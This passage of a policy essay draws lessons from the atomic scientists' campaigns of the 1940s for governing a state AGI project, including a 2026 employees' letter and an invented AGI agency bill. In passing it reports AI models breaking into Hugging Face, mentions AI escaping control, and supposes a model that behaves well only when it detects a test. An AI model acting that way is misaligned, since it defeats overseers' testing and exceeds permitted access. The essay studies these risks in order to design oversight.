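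A third group uses plans such as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously. This helps rebut the claim that international control of AI is unthinkable, but it is weak evidence that such control would work, since the Soviet Union never accepted the American plan. Hatz also repeats a more general caution from the literature that the early nuclear age happened only once and nobody can rerun it with a different policy.

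Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that analysts have paid too little attention to how these analogies treat command, safety and the idea of a Manhattan Project. She finds the comparison helpful in one respect, which is that both systems put enormous responsibility on individuals. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a released model does its damage later, through people who misuse it, rather than directly as a nuclear launch does. Nuclear policy also offers no precedent for giving the public a powerful tool that users can keep improving. Gibbons wants the government to have time to deal with the resulting threats, and a programme designed for racing would give it less time.

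The history of the bomb is another reason to be wary of calling an AGI project a "Manhattan Project". The commission's proposal defines success as acquiring AGI before anyone else. The original Manhattan Project had a similar goal, and most of its spending came after Germany had dropped out of the race for the bomb. An AGI project with the same purpose could easily continue after the reason for it had gone.

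A defender of the comparison could reply that advocates still have to persuade officials, and that institutions may have changed less than technology. Congress still works through committees and hearings, and presidents still hand difficult subjects to small advisory groups. Clayton's force somewhat resembles the Interim Committee, which also advised a president on a technology few officials understood. The committee had more expertise, since its members and advisers included scientists. None of the four leaders Trump named for the force is an AI researcher.

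Hatz gives this reply some support by showing that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies don't closely match. But the four subjects in the review don't include a government's own experts lobbying it. The nearest work is a 2015 study of Szilard by Katja Grace, who found that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success.

The politics have changed in at least two ways. In October 1945 the War Department needed Congress to pass a law, so the scientists could win by delaying it. AI companies in December 2026 can keep training models under existing law, so delay helps whoever wants to continue. The scientists also faced no industry with a fortune at stake. Newsroom America reports that Elon Musk alone spent nearly half a billion dollars on the 2026 elections, and that he and the political committees backing AI got almost nothing for their money. That result suggests wealthy opponents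 can lose, but they would still be harder for a small group of volunteers in a Washington hotel to match than the War Department was.

The history of the 1940s is most useful for questions about how a state AGI project would be run, such as who would sit on its board, what its staff could say, and who could overrule its director. Congress had to answer much the same questions in 1946. This history is a poor guide to whether anyone could control the AI that the project built.

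## What advocates can take from each campaign

Writers on AI policy have drawn several general lessons from the atomic scientists. The most discouraging comes from Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, who studied how Szilard, Bohr and others tried to influence atomic policy and concluded that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". In *Linkpost*, a review of their work, Langosco (2022) accepts only the weaker claim that people who want influence need a good model of the institutions they deal with.

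The defeat of the May–Johnson bill is the main evidence against the stronger version. The scientists who fought the bill in October 1945 had no votes in Congress, and three of the four members of the Scientific Panel publicly backed it. They still got the House hearings reopened, and the House never voted on the bill. Burja and Lerangis could fairly answer that one success in several attempts isn't reliable influence. But people in office didn't have reliable influence either. Ralph Bard sat on the Interim Committee but couldn't get the government to give Japan a specific warning. Three of the five AEC commissioners advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled them. Langosco's version fits the record better, because the scientists won in October with the help of lawyers who knew how Congress worked.

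### Checking the race and commissioning advice

Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* advises AI researchers to make sure a race is real before they call for speeding up, to be careful about secrecy, and not to give up their power as experts too easily. His examples include the bomb and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by about 1960, and analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, pressed for a rapid build-up. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, against about forty American ones.

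A reader objected that both of Belfield's cases involve overestimating a rival. Belfield himself mentions an error in the other direction, when American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. He replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and not claiming that either mistake is more common. His advice still holds, because an honest check can catch both kinds of mistake. In 1942 it might have revealed that Germany was not building a bomb, and in 1945 it would have corrected Byrnes's belief that Russia had no uranium.

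For AI, Belfield suggests watching whether a rival's best researchers stop publishing, where its computing power is, and what its government spends. Such evidence is easy to misread. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American AI chips for Chinese buyers, but that none had shipped. Counting approvals would therefore have overestimated China's supply, while counting only the chips inside China would have missed the restricted chips that Chinese developers could rent in overseas data centres until the department acted against the practice in November.

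Ord credits the atomic scientists with foresight and notable successes, "but not obviously creating good effects overall". He thinks Roosevelt made a large mistake by shutting them out of policy. Officials could have commissioned written advice from them without promising to follow it, as the government later did with RAND.

Belfield's example, RAND, is a warning about that model. Its analysts had official access and secret intelligence, but they spent years on a missile gap that didn't exist because the intelligence was wrong and few outsiders could check it. The General Advisory Committee was another version of what Ord recommends. Truman was free to reject its advice on the hydrogen bomb, but the AEC later used that advice against Oppenheimer. Governments should commission such advice, but it needs outside critics, and the advisers need legal protection.

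### Alerting a government

An advocate who wants a government to act on a new danger should take a specific finding to an official who can pay for a response. The British report of 1941 had far more effect than Einstein's letter because it estimated a bomb's size and cost, and Bush could take those estimates to Roosevelt. The Uranium Committee failed, holding meetings with almost no budget.

Officials today already know that AI matters. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the president's Super Intelligence Force will approach AI companies, public interest groups, religious organisations and others, so advocates can probably get a hearing. They should worry if the hearing doesn't oblige anyone to act. Advocates also lack a figure like the critical mass Frisch and Peierls calculated. Nobody can compute the chance that an advanced AI system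 will escape control, so they have to rely on incidents and test results, which are easier to dispute.

The physicists of 1939 attached no terms to their request, and the project they helped start outlasted its original purpose. Advocates who tell officials that AGI would be decisive may also help start a state project, so they should say at the same time what evidence would make it unnecessary and who should look for that evidence.

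### Arguing from inside

Bush and Conant had more effect than other insiders because they wrote to Stimson, who had authority over the subject and already trusted them. The Met Lab's "Prospectus on Nucleonics" went to Arthur Compton, who didn't know who was working on postwar policy. An employee of a state AGI project should therefore find out who will make the decision, address the argument to that person, and ask for a reply by a set date, so that they'll know the channel isn't working if no reply comes.

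Secrecy also kept the dissenters of 1945 from finding one another. AI researchers can still talk to their peers at other companies. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter accusing the Department of War of pressing their employers to drop ethical limits on military AI. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. A state project could stop such contact by classifying the work.

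Consulting colleagues also protects people from their own mistakes. Ord points out that when any one of several people can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everybody. He praises Fermi for accepting the majority view on publication in 1939. The same reasoning applies to an employee thinking of leaking a safety report. She is less likely to do something rash, or to keep quiet about something serious, if she can first ask ten trusted colleagues, which strict compartmentalization would prevent.

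Belfield thinks the scientists of 1945 should have resigned, or threatened to, more often. Rotblat's departure suggests that one person leaving silently changes nothing. A group of Met Lab scientists resigning together might have had some effect in 1943, when the Army still needed their reactor designs, but much less in 1945. AI researchers are probably in the stronger position now, though they could lose it if AI systems take over much of the research. The best time for them to ask for the right to consult colleagues and go to Congress is before they agree to join a state project.

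### Petitioning before a decision

A petition can work only if the decision is still open and an official has to make it. Szilard's petition met neither requirement, because preparations for the bombing were nearly complete and could continue without a new order. The Scientific Panel had earlier answered a question that Franck's committee did not ask, and Szilard's final text set conditions that the government could claim to have met. A petitioner should find out when the decision will be made and ask for a change that officials would not otherwise make.

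AI companies make such decisions often, so critics have more chances than Szilard had. But outsiders seldom learn in advance when a company will start a large training run or start using a new model for AI research. They may hear only about the public release, after the most dangerous period has passed.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

The closest recent equivalent to Szilard's petition is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Its website listed 1,171 names the next day, and the blogger Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

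Szilard's petition concerned one imminent act, while the 2026 signers asked for preparation and, as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not call for a slowdown now. People could therefore sign even if they disagreed about whether it was time to slow down. But the request had no deadline, and officials could easily welcome it without doing much. Szilard similarly gained eleven signatures in Chicago in July 1945 by weakening his text.

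The new letter had far more senior support. Its signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nobody from the Interim Committee or its Scientific Panel signed in 1945. On the other hand, the 2026 signers were a small part of their companies. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask on the first evening:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn, to the nearest hundred |
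|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8 per cent | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3 per cent | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9 per cent | 199 | 10,200 |

Farrington Daniels's figures imply that the Met Lab had an academic staff of about 225, so Szilard's seventy signers made up nearly a third of it if all of them were academic staff. The comparison with the companies is rough, since their totals presumably include many people who do no research. Still, a manager in 1945 faced a larger share of his own scientists, while the White House in 2026 faced some of the industry's leaders.

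The legal difference is just as large. The Army kept Szilard's petition secret, while the 2026 signers posted theirs on a public website and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore a poor test of whether staff can criticise their employers. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. Six stayed anonymous, The Hill reported.

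Szilard's petition never reached Truman, but the day after the 2026 letter appeared, Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development. Meta, by contrast, declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), and Google gave only a general statement about developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

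Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of September's White House accord: monitoring of models, internal teams to check the monitoring, outside auditors, and a committee of each company's board. These might make a company more careful, but none would let governments slow all the companies together, which the letter's signers wanted mainly because of competition. A bill in Congress comes closer. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. The letter may have helped, but Wiblin gives most of the credit for Congress's new interest to the Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

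### Blocking a bill

The scientists were able to stop the May–Johnson bill because the War Department needed Congress to pass it, the Senate had not settled which committee would handle it, and other people opposed it for their own reasons. Advocates in a similar position should read a bill as soon as it appears, demand hearings that include critics, and look for legislators who want a delay. The warning sign in 1945 was that a hearing on the bill closed after one day with no witnesses from the laboratories.

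A dispute over which House committees will handle AI has already begun. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January 2027, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues write that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against such a panel to protect their jurisdictions. A bill for a state AGI agency could get stuck in this dispute, as the May–Johnson bill did in an earlier one.

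Sponsors of a state AGI project could put its agency in a bill that Congress has to pass. In November members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which a president can't easily veto. A few pages on AGI could be added in the same way and pass without a separate hearing. Opponents would have to watch the defence bill as closely as any bill with "AI" in its title. If a president built the project under existing powers, opponents would have no bill to block and would have to fight over its funding.

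### Supplying a replacement

Defeating the May–Johnson bill left the Army in charge until Congress passed a different one. The scientists had a replacement to support because Newman, Miller and Levi could write one and McMahon chaired a committee that could hear it. If advocates offer only objections, someone else will probably draft the next bill.

McMahon's substitute for the May–Johnson bill came eleven weeks after the original. Wiblin expects the decisive period for AI policy to be the days and weeks after some shocking event, and he wants people to draft laws now. He is right that starting afterwards would be risky, since the atomic scientists' allies worked quickly and would still have been too slow for a window that short.

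Sponsors should be easier to find than in 1945. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills. Getting enough votes is a bigger problem. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' House total at 259 or more, higher than Wiblin's count, so overriding a veto would take up to 31 Republicans there and 11 in the Senate. McMahon had Truman's support by February 1946, so he never had to overcome a veto.

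Advocates may therefore do better with individual measures than with a comprehensive law. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting could win enough votes to override a veto. Both would be useful if a state project came later, provided they covered government staff and contractors as well as private employees.

### Defending a bill after a shock

After the Canadian spy arrests of 1946, the scientists' public campaign helped limit Vandenberg's military board, but they had no popular argument ready for the bill's section on open science. An advocate should work out which clauses a crisis would threaten and start explaining them before one happens. If allies keep praising the bill but stop mentioning one of its clauses, that clause is probably lost.

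Wiblin expects another AI disaster to turn the public against the companies and make "ban superintelligence" a popular slogan. That would help supporters of a strict safety law. A spy case could instead build support for tighter export controls. Members of both parties called for them in November, after US officials concluded that a woman close to the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia was a Chinese intelligence asset.

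Wiblin also thinks China may be stealing the files that contain American AI models. Proof of this would give Congress good reason to require better security, but a hastily written secrecy clause might also cover the results of failed safety tests. Advocates could have a narrower clause ready that protects the files a thief would need and leaves employees free to report the tests.

### Keeping influence once an agency exists

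The 1946 Act gave scientists a legal right to advise the AEC, but their influence depended on a president who would listen, access to the facts, and safety from reprisals. Even the AEC's chairmen lacked some of that access. Lilienthal could not discuss targets, and Gordon Dean learned of a weapons transfer only after Truman had decided on it. When an agency's leaders learn of important decisions late, its advisers have probably lost influence too.

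No AGI agency exists yet, but Congress can already supervise the officials who would create one. The Senate confirms many senior appointments and can question or delay nominees. Democrats will control subpoenas from 3 January 2027, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations they have promised. Advocates would need an organisation outside the agency to follow these appointments and inquiries for years. They should also try to keep more than one committee informed. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had little competition in Congress, and under McMahon it pressed for a larger arsenal.

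### Reading an invented bill

Suppose a senator introduces an American AGI Agency Act in 2027 with the stated purpose of building AGI "before any other country". The table takes five questions that critics could ask about the May–Johnson bill and applies them to this imaginary one.

| Question | What the invented bill provides | An amendment to request |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes its heads? | The president appoints nine part-time board members, and they choose a director whom only they can dismiss | Five full-time members, whom the president can remove only for stated causes |
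| May officers run it? | The director may be a serving military or intelligence officer | A civilian director, with a separate office for military uses |
| What research can it forbid? | Any work that "may contribute" to AGI | Only training runs above a stated amount of computing power, with safety research exempt |
| What may staff say? | Everything about the agency's models is secret until the director releases it, with up to ten years in prison for disclosure | A list of protected subjects, and a right to report dangers to Congress |
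| Who outside can inspect it? | The director reports once a year to the two armed services committees | Inspectors with their own technical staff, who can test models during training and report to several committees |

The clauses cause trouble when a single event involves all of them, though each has a reasonable defence. Part-time posts might attract eminent people, an officer may be the best manager available, and secrecy makes theft harder.

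Imagine a tester at the agency finds that a half-trained model behaves well only when it detects a test. She tells the director, an Air Force general legally charged with reaching AGI first, and he decides to continue training. The board meets next month and will hear about the model from him. She can't ask a university group to repeat her test, because the results are secret and the agency has forbidden similar work elsewhere. She would risk prison by telling a senator. The armed services committees may read about it in the next annual report, by which time training will have finished.

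Under the amended bill she could go to the inspectors, who could test the model themselves and warn the board and Congress within days. Ord gives a good reason to want a second group of experts. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed the calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The calculation was correct, but in 1954 the weapons scientists, with more time and experience, made a serious mistake. They expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 5 megatons and got about three times as much, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. Ord suggests asking one team to argue against going ahead and another to redo the analysis independently.

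The amendments have drawbacks. Adding inspectors increases the number of people who could leak, and a limit based on computing power will go out of date as developers learn to do more with less. The rule on dismissals could also backfire. In 1945 James Newman wanted the president to have more control over the commissioners. A safety advocate facing a president who wants to race might prefer commissioners who are hard to dismiss, but the same rule would make it harder for a cautious president to remove reckless commissioners.

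The question about inspection matters even without an agency. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's current arrangements a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of mid-October, the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

The five questions also leave a gap, because a bomb does nothing dangerous on its own while workers are building it. An AGI bill should state who can stop a training run and how quickly. The 1946 Act required the president to approve bomb production at least once a year, but a yearly decision would be far too slow for AI. The bill's purpose clause also needs amending. Congress could require an independent estimate of rival projects every six months, and a new funding vote if no rival is close.

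### How far to trust these lessons

The scientists attempted most of these tasks only once, in one country and over one technology. They defeated one bill and lost one section of another, so nobody can say how often the same methods would work. Each result also had several possible causes. In October 1945 the scientists benefited from public sympathy, a quarrel in the Senate and friends in the executive branch, and we cannot tell whether two of these would have been enough. Ord calls the bomb something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers attempted it during the war. That helps with questions about building a bomb, but it gives us nothing to compare with the scientists' campaigns in Congress.

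Many of the accounts also come from people who took part. Szilard taped his recollections long afterwards, Byron Miller wrote a history of a law he had helped to draft, and the AEC employed its own historians. Scientists who signed nothing left fewer records, so the surviving accounts probably make the laboratories seem more political than they were. The lessons about Congress are more reliable than those about the bomb's use, because hearings, bills and votes left public records. Much of what is known about Szilard's meeting with Byrnes comes from the memories of two men who disliked each other.
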